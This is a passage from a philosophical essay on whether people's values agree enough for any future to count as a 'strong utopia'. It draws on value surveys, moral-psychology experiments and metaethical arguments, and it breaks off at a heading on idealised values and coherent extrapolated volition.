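The typical change was small. The standard deviation rose by about 0.004 per round on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.024 between the first round and the seventh, and divergence slowed over time. Among 33 countries with data for each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike in their values.

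The survey is good evidence that national cultures have not been merging, but all these figures compare national averages, which leave out much of the disagreement between people. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. They also found that countries with more internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa, tend to be closer to the world average, perhaps because the answers of opposing groups partly cancel out in the national average.

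### Agreement about what is good, and disagreement about how much

Studies of a different kind find that people's values have much more in common. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website decided whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. Each scenario had two outcomes, and the scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

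The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one. About 490,000 visitors also gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these split people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women had the stronger preference.

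Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into western, eastern and southern clusters, and MIT News reported that southern countries showed a stronger preference for saving the young than eastern ones did. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The overall pattern of answers was the same in every country, but its strength varied a lot.

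Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. They also had to pick one of two outcomes, and people who think age should make no difference had no direct way to say so. The official German rules on driverless cars, published in 2017, take that position and forbid any distinction by age.

Anthropologists' records avoid the bias towards people who play games online. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used records from 60 societies to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. In the records,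 people consistently regarded these behaviours as good. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) used software to search records from another 196 societies for words linked to the seven behaviours, and again found most of them in most places.

This is strong evidence against the idea that moralities vary without limit. But two societies that both approve of helping relatives and dividing things fairly can still disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job. The records show which behaviours people praise, but they contain much less information about what happens when two of those behaviours conflict.

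A future's score depends on how much weight each good thing gets. Suppose two people both value freedom and happiness, but the first gives freedom nine times the weight of happiness and the second does the reverse. Only two futures are feasible. One scores 100 for freedom and 20 for happiness, and the other scores 20 for freedom and 100 for happiness. Each person gives their favourite future a weighted score of 92 and the other future 28. If extinction counts as zero, each person considers the other's favourite about 30% as good as their own. They therefore have no strong utopia in common, even though they agree completely about which things are good.

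### Judgements about populations and suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on disputes in population ethics. They tested how ordinary people weigh suffering, the creation of new lives and the size of a population. Most of the participants were Americans doing paid tasks online, so the results are weak evidence about other cultures.

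In one study, 474 people imagined a world of a thousand inhabitants who were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Half answered a version in which everyone was happy for part of the time. The average answer was about 75%, which implies that each unhappy person counts about three times as much as a happy one.

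Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. An answer one standard deviation below the mean would be about 59%, and one above would be about 93%. If people simply add up happiness and weighted misery, these answers imply weights on misery of about 1.4 and 12.5.

Differences of this size matter for strong utopia. Suppose that 99% of people in some future flourish and 1% are miserable, and that the best feasible future has the same number of people, all flourishing. With a weight of 3 on misery, the first future has 0.99 − 3 × 0.01, or 96%, of the value of the best one. With a weight of 12.5, it has about 87%. People with these two weights would be equally confident that this future is better than nothing, but only those with the lower weight would call it a strong utopia. The cutoff is a weight of 4, which corresponds to an answer of 80% in the experiment and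 is well within the normal range.

People seem to require much more pleasure to offset suffering when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which 14 people could press an imaginary button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and when asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody named a figure below 800. The pilot was tiny, and people's choices may reflect a rule against hurting others more than their view of which outcome is better.

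Participants thought that adding one extremely happy person to a world of neutral lives made it better by about as much as adding one extremely unhappy person made it worse. This suggests that most people don't share the person-affecting idea that creating happy people does no good. But it is hard to reconcile with the same researchers' finding that people think a world needs three happy people for each unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may use different considerations when they judge a change and when they judge a whole population. If so, the weight a person gives to suffering depends partly on how the question is asked.

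The results on population size fit any simple theory even less well. In another study, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. About half of them considered civilisations in which everyone was happy. On average, this group preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, as the total view implies, but they also preferred one billion to ten billion. The standard deviation in the second comparison was about 2 on a seven-point scale, so individuals disagreed a great deal. When participants could name any size for a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million.

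Taken literally, this would mean that the median participant's view is closer to a bounded one than to a total one, and that they think a hundred billion happy people is too many. But the instructions left open whether other human populations existed, and several people mentioned overcrowding although they had been told to assume there was none. Still, nothing here suggests that most people want to fill the universe with as much happiness as it can hold.

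Professional philosophers have had longer to think, but they have not settled on one theory. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions. The three main families of ethical theory are consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which gives independent weight to duties and rights) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character), and none of them won a majority. Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, did have majority support, at 62.1% according to a comment on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers do not offer even the majority views as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

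### How bad extinction would be

The share formula assigns extinction a value of zero, and most people think extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 Chinese participants called extinction within the next century a bad outcome. Between 6% and 10% in each country called it good, and the rest said it would be neither. The two countries look very similar, although the samples were small and came from online panels.

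People disagree more about how much worse extinction is than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) slightly changed the numbers in a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Given no further information, 83% of the British participants and 88% of the Americans ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chooses the second finds extinction "uniquely bad".

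These views can be placed on a scale where no catastrophe is worth 100% and extinction 0%. A person who thinks the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe is greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction would put it below 50%. A person who cares mostly about the long future and expects humanity to recover could put it above 99%.

Schubert and colleagues tried several versions of the question in Britain and the United States. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

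| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile but does not kill them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors certain to have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people who answer the plain question seem to be thinking of the immediate victims. More people notice the loss of the species when the victims are zebras, or when humans become sterile instead of dying, though the rise for sterility in the American sample was too small to be statistically significant. When the question guarantees a wonderful future, a large majority sides with Parfit. People who work on or care most about preventing human extinction mostly side with him without being prompted.

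### Telling disagreement about values from disagreement about facts

The majority answer to the same question can therefore reverse depending on what people are told about the future. Two people who disagree about extinction may want the same things but expect different futures. Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in a separate survey of 183 Americans, in which people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

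Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. In the standard example of a disagreement that is not fundamental, people in another society kill their parents before old age because they believe that everyone enters the afterlife in the bodily condition in which they died. They may love their parents as much as we love ours, and they would presumably give up the practice if they gave up the belief.

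To show that a disagreement is fundamental, we have to check that both sides are judging the same act, and then rule out other explanations of why they judge it differently. One side may have false beliefs about the facts, be biased by self-interest, or be reasoning badly. Moral realists often offer such explanations, which John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call "defusing" explanations in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). The realist Richard Boyd expected that agreement on non-moral matters would remove nearly all the moral disagreements that arise in ordinary life. Whether he was right matters here even to people who reject realism, because disagreements that depend on factual mistakes should shrink as a civilisation learns more.

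The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a fundamental disagreement during fieldwork among the Hopi in Arizona in the 1940s. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering, and found none. The Hopi even seemed to think of animals as closer to humans than most white Americans did. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude towards animal suffering.

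This difference would matter a great deal for the long-run future, because someone who counts animal pain and someone who does not could reach opposite verdicts on a future full of wild animals. But the evidence for it is thin. Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that an outsider can hardly ever be sure of understanding an act as the people involved do. Hopi adults may have seen what Brandt considered torture as something else. He also may not have asked about every belief that might explain their attitude.

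Doris and Plakias wanted more systematic evidence, and took their main example from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's research on honour in the American South. In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent employers across the country letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters he admitted to killing a man who had boasted in public of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he admitted to stealing cars. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did, but there was no such difference for the thief. Southerners seemed to think that a grave insult partly excuses violence, since they were not more forgiving of criminals in general.

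None of the usual ways of explaining away a moral disagreement fits this case well. The employers all received the same letter and had nothing to gain from excusing a stranger. Northerners and southerners probably agree about what a killing does to the victim, and there is no reason to think that either group reasons worse. Doris and Plakias tentatively concluded that the disagreement may be fundamental. A realist could reply that some hidden difference in belief will turn up, but Doris and Plakias think that anyone who offers such an explanation has to produce evidence for it in each case.

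I find the honour example more convincing than Brandt's, because the letters about theft rule out the possibility that some employers were just more lenient about crime in general. But it is less useful for scoring futures, because the employers may have disagreed only about when violence is excusable. They could still have agreed that a world without insults or killings would be better, which is the kind of judgement that belongs in an axiology.

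Experiments can get closer to isolating differences in values by fixing the facts in advance. People might require more happiness than suffering because they think torture is more intense than falling in love, which is a factual belief about experiences. So in a later study, Caviola and colleagues told 278 participants that the happiness and the unhappiness were both mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that an hour of each would leave a person exactly neutral. They excluded the few who would not accept this.

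The average requirement was then about 61%, down from about 65% in an earlier study of mild experiences that fixed their intensity less firmly. The proportion of people satisfied with 50% or 51% happiness rose from about 20% to 37%. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the extra weight people gave to suffering came from beliefs about intensity. More than a third of participants treated equal amounts of happiness and suffering as cancelling out, but most of the others still wanted a clear surplus of happiness, even though they accepted the same description of the facts. This is about as close as a survey has come to isolating a fundamental disagreement about the value of a population.

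The World Values Survey was not designed to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. It records that someone thinks divorce is never justifiable, but not whether they think so because God forbids it, because it harms children, or because vows matter in themselves. If the first two reasons rest on mistakes, better information could change the answer. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar religions have more similar values, even after they allowed for wealth, location and political rights. Disagreement about religious facts may therefore explain some of the divergence, although we cannot tell how much from their data.

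### From present opinions to the long-run future

Agreement about health, wealth and freedom is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks, because these three things are useful for almost any purpose. People who vote for the same hospital today could want very different things from a civilisation able to design new kinds of mind, just as rival theories of wellbeing could have very different implications for such a civilisation.

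The cooperative morals raise the same doubt. If Curry and colleagues are right, people everywhere approve of sharing disputed resources because every society has had to deal with disputes over them. A very rich civilisation might have far fewer such disputes. Some people would then still value fairness for its own sake, while others would no longer have a use for it, and we can't learn from the ethnographic records how many people are in each group.

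Surveys can also make people look further apart than they are. Australians and Pakistanis who disagree about childhood obedience may both want their children to have good lives but differ over how to achieve that. Disputes about abortion or euthanasia are weak evidence of how much people would disagree in a society with no unwanted pregnancies or incurable disease. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so measured disagreement is not even a rough estimate of how much people would disagree about the best feasible futures.

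Some survey answers are too unstable to support long extrapolation. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, Americans ranked eight problems, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers also found a way to lower, from 20% to 9.5%, the median probability of extinction that people said would make preventing it the top priority. This had no detectable effect on how much people favoured preventing extinction over those other problems.

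Surveys cannot observe idealised values, which are the values a person would hold after full information and careful reflection, but the experiments on extinction do show how a small amount of information can change people's answers. Telling British participants that the future would be long and happy raised the proportion who found extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 77%. The majority view reversed, but the minority was still 23%, so two participants picked at random were as likely to disagree as before. In the United States, the chance of disagreement rose from about 30% to 44%.

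## Whether disagreement shows that the future has no single value

Some of the disagreement in these surveys and experiments would probably remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Many people conclude from such disagreement that there is no truth about values at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient Greek philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks a thing bad and another thinks it good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

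Disagreement about values does not by itself show that the future has no single value. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) uses the example of slavery, which the ancient Greeks thought permissible and we think wrong. This disagreement shows only that no opinion about slavery has had everyone's support, since the Greeks may have been mistaken. Anyone who argues from disagreement to the absence of a fact needs a further premise.

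### The argument from relativity

The best-known argument from moral disagreement against objective values is in J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In his argument from relativity, Mackie treats disagreement as evidence and asks what would best explain it.

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, and people seldom manage to resolve the differences.
2. The better explanation is that each code reflects the way of life of the people who accept it. The worse one is that everyone perceives the same objective values, but most people perceive them badly.
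3. So, probably, there are no objective values.

Mackie's example was monogamy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity*, a guide for students, explains that people in monogamous societies think monogamy is good because it is the established practice where they live, not because they discovered that it is good. Elsewhere they would probably think something else. Mackie knew opponents could reply that all societies share general principles but apply them differently in different circumstances. He thought this answered only part of the problem, because people often condemn an act from an immediate reaction rather than by applying a principle.

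Mackie is usually read as an error theorist. On that reading, his argument would establish that there is no fact about how valuable any future is, which is the most sweeping claim people make when they call value undefined. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes that reading. Mackie's stated thesis was "There are no objective values", which leaves room for values of some other kind. If such values exist, his argument supports only the milder claim that a future has a value relative to some view.

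Enoch defends an uncompromising moral realism, which holds that some moral truths are objective and do not reduce to facts about nature. He doubts that disagreement always needs an explanation, because people reason so badly that agreement may be more surprising. Like Mackie, he accepts that some moral disagreement would remain even if everyone got the nonmoral facts right. For example, a Nazi who learned the physiology of pain might still not believe in human rights.

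But he thinks realists can easily explain the disagreement that remains. Moral questions are complicated, people find it hard to imagine other lives, and they tend to believe what suits them. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, hardly anyone agrees, because anyone who did would have to give up most of their belongings or think of themselves as a terrible person. Self-interest also explains why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have little at stake. And it predicts which side they will take, such as why slavery had more support in the American South than in the North.

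This explanation works less well for disagreements about the long-run future. A person may have a selfish motive for denying that distant generations matter, but is unlikely to have one for preferring the average view to the total view. Realists have to rely more on other explanations, such as that nobody can imagine the 10²⁰ blissful minds in Future T, or that we learned our moral concepts from cases nothing like it. These explanations are plausible, but they apply to everyone, so they don't help us tell whose ranking is mistaken. A realist who relies on them too heavily, or who accepts the argument that evolution shaped our values without regard to their truth, is left with moral facts that nobody can know, which Enoch calls "a very small comfort".

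Other philosophers doubt the realist explanations. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, criticises two of them, including the claim that people on both sides of these disputes share the same values.

The force of Mackie's argument also depends on whether a person has strong independent reasons for or against realism, because those reasons affect whether they find the realist explanations more plausible than his. Enoch concedes that if people had converged on the same moral views, as Derek Parfit hoped they would under ideal conditions, that might have been evidence for realism, so the lack of convergence makes realism somewhat less plausible.

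### When neither side seems to be at fault

Another argument starts from disagreements that reasoning cannot resolve. Suppose a defender of the total view and a defender of the average view know all the relevant facts and make no errors of logic. The first ranks Future W, which has 10¹⁵ people, far above the much smaller Future C. The second ranks C slightly higher, because 1% of the people in W are miserable. If there were a fact about which future is better, one of them would be missing it, even though neither has reasoned badly. The argument's conclusion is that there is no such fact.

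Enoch replies with an example from arithmetic. Joan and John, who are careful and intelligent, separately do the same long calculation and get different answers. You can find no sign that either was tired or careless. You would still conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, because you already believe that a calculation has only one right answer. A realist can similarly treat the dispute about C and W as evidence that someone has made a mistake, even if nobody can say what it was.

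This reply defends realism against the argument but gives nobody a reason to become a realist. The two cases also differ. Joan and John can usually check each other's work and find the mistake, and people have found such mistakes often enough that we are confident there was one. Population ethics has no comparable record, so someone undecided about realism could reasonably see the dispute about C and W as better evidence that there is no fact of the matter than a dispute about a sum would be.

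The argument also doesn't have to refute realism in general to succeed here. Enoch observes that it applies only to moral questions on which faultless disagreement is possible, while his realism requires only that some moral truths are objective. But how to rank very large futures is among the most disputed questions in ethics. It could be objectively true that slavery is wrong even if there were no objective truth about whether C is better than W.

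To avoid accusing one side of a mistake, some realists say that the most disputed questions are indeterminate. If they are, the true axiology leaves the relative value of some pairs of futures undefined. But Enoch points out that if it is indeterminate whether C is better than W, the defenders of the total and average views are both mistaken, because each thinks there is a definite answer.

Prabhpal Singh argues that disagreement among experts does not threaten realism either, though it may seem harder to explain away than disagreement among the public. One reason Singh gives is that the argument from expert disagreement undermines itself, because anyone who makes it must accept so much normativity that a realist can go on to posit objective moral facts.

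### Values as functions of brains

Soares reached an anti-realist position without relying on disagreement. In the essay that introduced strong utopia, he wrote that there is "no value system written in the stars". His argument has roughly three steps.

1. A value can move us to act only if it is in some sense already in us.
2. If a standard existed somewhere outside us and nothing in us favoured it, its mere existence would give us no reason to follow it.
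3. So when we call a future better or worse, our standard must be some function of our own brains, probably a very complicated one that nobody has worked out.

To illustrate the second step, he imagines a pile of sand on some planet that happens to spell out a utility function in Morse code. Hardly anyone would adopt that utility function as their own.

The conclusion is that value is relative to a valuer, as speed is relative to the train or the track, but can still be well defined. The value of future x by Soares's standards would be definite if his brain determines a complete ranking of futures. He could be wrong about that value, because he might not know what his values imply. He can therefore call our present values flawed, meaning that they fall short of other standards that are also in us.

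One valuer's standards need not be selfish. Soares imagines alien ant-people who are about to wipe out a weaker species, the Fuzzies, and see nothing wrong with it. This would be terrible by his standards, and he would want to protect the Fuzzies whether or not any of the aliens agreed or thanked him.

A realist will reject the first two steps as an account of what makes value judgements true. Our beliefs about arithmetic are in our brains too, but our brains don't make them true. The pile of sand is also an odd analogy for a moral fact, because realists think the reason to prevent suffering lies in what suffering is like, and nothing about an inscription in sand is comparable.

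Enoch makes a related point about Gilbert Harman, who argued that people ought to do something only if they would be motivated to do it under suitable conditions. On this view, if people's motives differ enough, no "ought" applies to everyone. Harman accepted that we therefore cannot truly say that Hitler ought to have acted differently. Enoch thinks that only people who are already very suspicious of realism have a reason to accept Harman's premise, so it cannot be used to refute realists. Soares's second step cannot be used to refute them either, for the same reason.

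Another difficulty is that different people's brains may yield different standards, though Soares often writes of "our" values as if there were only one. Bensinger predicted that a process that extrapolated only his own values would give the same ultimate answers as one that started from everyone's, partly because he would want it to take everyone else into account. If he is right about himself and the same is true of everyone else, there is a single human standard, even though no standard exists independently of us. If people's standards do differ, "what we value" cannot rank futures until someone specifies how to combine them.

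### Choosing an axiology

Lukas Gloor's *Population ethics without axiology* (2022) reaches a similar position. Gloor starts from the claim that nothing has value in itself, and that things are good only because they fulfil someone's interests or goals. He draws on the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having children to making promises. It is good to keep a promise, but that is no reason to make as many promises as possible. Similarly, it is good for people to flourish if they exist, but that need not be a reason to create more of them.

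When a population and its goals are fixed, this gives fairly clear guidance. But our choices about the future help determine who will exist and what they will want. Gloor distinguishes the perspective of people who already exist or are sure to exist from that of people who merely might, and he thinks there is no neutral way to weigh the two. Possible people would also disagree with one another. One might ask us to maximise her chance of a good life, even at some risk of a bad one. Another might not mind never existing, and ask us above all not to give him a bad life.

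We cannot grant both requests, so anyone who wants a complete ranking of futures has to choose whose requests come first. Depending on that choice, they will arrive at a version of the total view, a person-affecting view, or anti-natalism, the view that we should not create people.

Gloor adds that if one person badly wants to live forever and another does not, few of us would say that one of them must be wrong. People do tend to say that someone must be wrong when they disagree about population ethics, but Gloor would rather extend the same tolerance to these disagreements. He compares doing the most moral thing to being athletically fit. A sprinter and a marathon runner can both be extremely fit, and no further fact settles which of them is fitter.

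The step from life goals to axiology is the weak point. A person's choice about how long to live mainly affects that person, whereas the choice between C and T determines whether 10²⁰ minds exist and what their lives are like. A commenter, also a subjectivist, further objected that someone can regard an axiology as merely their own and still hold that certain experiences are good whatever the people who have them want. The commenter added that under an objective axiology, what is good for people could depend partly on their goals, so such an axiology would be compatible with their freedom to choose those goals. Gloor agreed that "population ethics without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title.

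With that correction, the argument supports the claim that value is relative to a view. It also allows people to leave the choice between appeals open, which leaves gaps in their own rankings. But *Population ethics without axiology* rejects some rankings. Its "minimal morality" applies whatever else a person aims at, and normally rules out creating minds that will regret being born. It also rules out creating minds for a life of constant misery, even if their creators make them want to exist. Similarly, some rankings of fitness are unacceptable, since someone who cannot climb a flight of stairs is less fit than both the sprinter and the marathon runner.

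### Whether a state of affairs can be good

All these arguments assume that it makes sense to call a future good, which some philosophers deny. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative, because "this is a red book" can be split into "this is a book" and "this is red". "Big" is attributive, because "this is a big flea" cannot be split that way. If it could, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. A good burglar, for example, need not be a good person. This argument can be applied to futures.

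1. To call something good is to call it good of its kind, and the kind supplies the standard.
2. "Event" and "state of affairs" do not name kinds that supply a standard.
3. So it makes no sense to ask how good an event or a state of affairs is, unless the context adds a standard.

Geach's example was Caesar's murder, which was bad for Caesar as a living creature but good for him as someone who wanted people to worship him as a god. We can also judge it as an act by his murderers. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was simply a good or bad event. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *On Goodness and Normativity*, drew on Geach's distinction to reject an argument that good people, good tennis players and good toasters must all share a property of goodness.

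Philippa Foot used a similar doubt to argue against consequentialism in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985). Consequentialists ask how it could be right to bring about a worse state of affairs when a better one is possible. Foot replied that "a better state of affairs" has no clear meaning as a foundation for morality. Within morality, the phrase can describe what a benevolent person aims at, such as the good of other people. But benevolence is only one of the virtues, and justice sometimes forbids us to pursue what benevolence aims at.

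If these philosophers are right, there is no fact about how valuable the future is, because nobody has said what it would be good as or good for. Many other evaluative facts would remain. For instance, C could still be good for everyone in it.

Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, replies that "good" has both predicative and attributive uses. This seems to fit how people talk, since we can call a well-made torture rack a good rack and still think it bad that it exists. John Broome's defence of impersonal value is more useful for measuring futures. In *Goodness Is Reducible to Betterness* (1993), he argued that "better than" is basic and can express everything we need to say about goodness. The share formula relies only on this relation, and it uses extinction as zero regardless of whether extinction is good or bad in some absolute sense.

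We seem to understand some comparisons between outcomes without answering the question a follower of Geach could ask, "better as what?" Most people think a drought that kills ten people is less bad than an otherwise identical one that kills ten thousand, and they don't have to consider what makes something a good drought. Comparisons between outcomes that contain different people are harder to understand. If almost nobody in C would exist in T, it is at least unclear how C could be better *for them* than T. To say that C is better, we need the impersonal sense of "better" that Geach rejected.

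On Foot's account, too, we could still rank futures by how fully they achieve what a benevolent person would want. But a total hedonist and someone who gives misery a thousand times the weight of happiness can both be benevolent, and they want very different futures. The value of the future would then depend on which benevolent person we chose.

### Futures that one view cannot rank

Even a person who is sure what makes futures better may be unable to rank some of them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. This may be true of a civilisation devoted to art and one devoted to contemplation.

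Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang considers a series of sculptors that starts with the bad one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It seems unlikely that one small step could turn a sculptor whom we can compare with Mozart into one whom we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But neither was more creative, and they were not equals either, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo would still not have surpassed Mozart. Chang says that they were "on a par". Broome instead explains such cases by saying that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is.

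On any of these accounts, a ranking with gaps can still rule out some futures. Suppose that, on one view, art and contemplation are both valuable but have no exact weights. Each has between a third and two thirds of the total weight, and one future is better than another only if it scores higher on every weighting in that range. Extinction scores zero, and only four futures are feasible. The last three columns each use one weighting and show each future's score as a share of the best score available on it.

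| Future | Art | Contemplation | Share with a third of the weight on art | Share with equal weights | Share with two thirds on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| Q | 40 | 100 | 100% | 91% | 75% |
| R | 30 | 30 | 37.5% | 39% | 37.5% |
| M | 77 | 77 | 96% | 100% | 96% |

R is worse than the other three futures on every weighting, and its share is never above 39%, so it is definitely not a strong utopia. The view gives no ranking between P and Q and no exact share for P. P's share ranges from 75% to 100% depending on the weighting, and the view favours no weighting over the others, so there is no answer to whether P is a strong utopia. M also has no exact share, and the view does not rank it above P or Q. But M's share is at least 96% on every permitted weighting, so it is a strong utopia on all of them.

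This pattern does not depend on the details of the example. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the expected utility theorem without completeness. If a ranking of gambles meets the theorem's other conditions, including a suitable form of continuity, it corresponds to a set of value functions. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set. An incomplete ranking can therefore still settle whether some futures are strong utopias.

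People who believe in complete rankings reply that the gaps are only ignorance. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant mountains is higher will still not know after one of them grows by a metre, even though one must be higher or they must be equal. Our reaction to slightly improved futures might be uncertainty of the same kind. But we know how to measure the height of a mountain, and nobody has described a similar measurement that would settle how much art is worth a given amount of contemplation.

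### Infinite worlds

A single view with exact weights can also fail to produce a number if the universe is infinite, as some cosmologists think it may be. Suppose there are infinitely many planets, half with one happy person (+1) and half with one miserable person (−1). If we count happy and miserable people alternately, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. We can also count two happy people for each miserable one without running out of either, and then the total grows without limit. The people are the same both times, and the total view gives no reason to count them in one order rather than the other.

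The problem remains even if everyone is happy, because total value is then infinite and stays infinite whether humanity adds a billion flourishing people or goes extinct. The denominator of the share formula becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In *Infinite Ethics*, Nick Bostrom called the practical result "infinitarian paralysis", since no act would be better than any other.

An additive view can avoid this by counting only the difference humanity makes, as long as that difference is finite. In a finite universe, this gives the same ranking as counting everything. But if our choices affect infinitely many people, the problem returns. Forethought lists mistakes about infinite value among the ways a future civilisation could go badly wrong.

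### What follows if the arguments succeed

The arguments would have different effects on the claim that some future achieves 95% of the future's potential value.

| If it is true that | then the claim |
|---|---|
| There are no values of any kind | is never true, although a person can still use the formula to describe their own ranking |
| Values are functions of brains | is incomplete until someone names a valuer |
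| People may choose between axiologies | is incomplete until someone names an axiology, and a person may decline to choose one |
| States of affairs cannot be good or bad | means nothing until someone supplies a standard, such as what benevolent people want |
| Some futures are incomparable or on a par | may be true of some futures, false of others, and have no answer for the rest |
| The universe is infinite | may have no answer even on one precise view |

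If all the arguments failed and realism were true, the claim could have a single correct answer, but people might still have different goals. Suppose the total hedonist is right, and T is the best of the three futures. The holder of the bounded view, who thinks T is no better than extinction, might never be convinced. Enoch accepts that no method is guaranteed to lead people to the moral truth, but he doesn't think this is an objection to realism.

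People could also agree about what each of them means by "good" and still not know what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, discusses two communities that treat different predicates as basic. Each could speak truly in its own language. In science, they might then ask whose distinctions are more natural. But if a community wanted to fill the universe with T's minds, learning that its word for "good" was the less natural one would not obviously give it a reason to stop.

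Even someone who came to believe that T was best might not want it. Forethought considers future decision-makers who have the right moral beliefs but do not care. Enoch's reply to Harman makes this easier to imagine, because Enoch denies that moral truths apply only to people they could motivate. In contrast, two error theorists who both want C share a goal, although neither thinks that any fact makes C better.

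## Whether reflection would bring people's values together

Most people have never had to choose between Future C's hundred billion flourishing people and Future T's 10²⁰ blissful minds, so their first answer may be a poor guide to what they would think after years of study. Many writers on the long-run future therefore care less about people's present values than about their idealised values, the ones they would hold after such reflection. If everyone's idealised values agreed, even an anti-realist could speak of "the future's potential value" without specifying whose values they meant.

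### What idealising a person involves

In the easiest cases, idealising someone means correcting one mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Working out what Fred would want for the whole future involves several choices that don't arise in the box example.

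1. We choose whose values to start from, such as one person's or those of everyone alive.
2. We choose what to add. Nearly every account adds true beliefs about non-moral facts, and some also add time, intelligence, a vivid imagination or sympathy.
3. We choose an order, since the arguments a person meets early may affect how they respond to later ones.
4. We decide when to stop, perhaps after a fixed time or when further thought no longer changes anything.
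5. We decide what counts as agreement. People might need identical values, or only values close enough to share a strong utopia.

When we combine several people's values, it also matters whether we do so before or after reflection. A commenter on the forum post *CEV* thought it would be much better to combine people's wishes first and extrapolate the result than to do it the other way round. Suppose one person gives freedom 40% of the weight and happiness the rest, while another gives freedom 70%. Suppose also that reflection raises any weight above 50% to 90% and lowers any weight below 50% to 10%. If we average first, freedom gets 55%, which reflection raises to 90%. If each person reflects first, they give freedom 10% and 90%, and the average is 50%.

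### From the ideal observer to CEV

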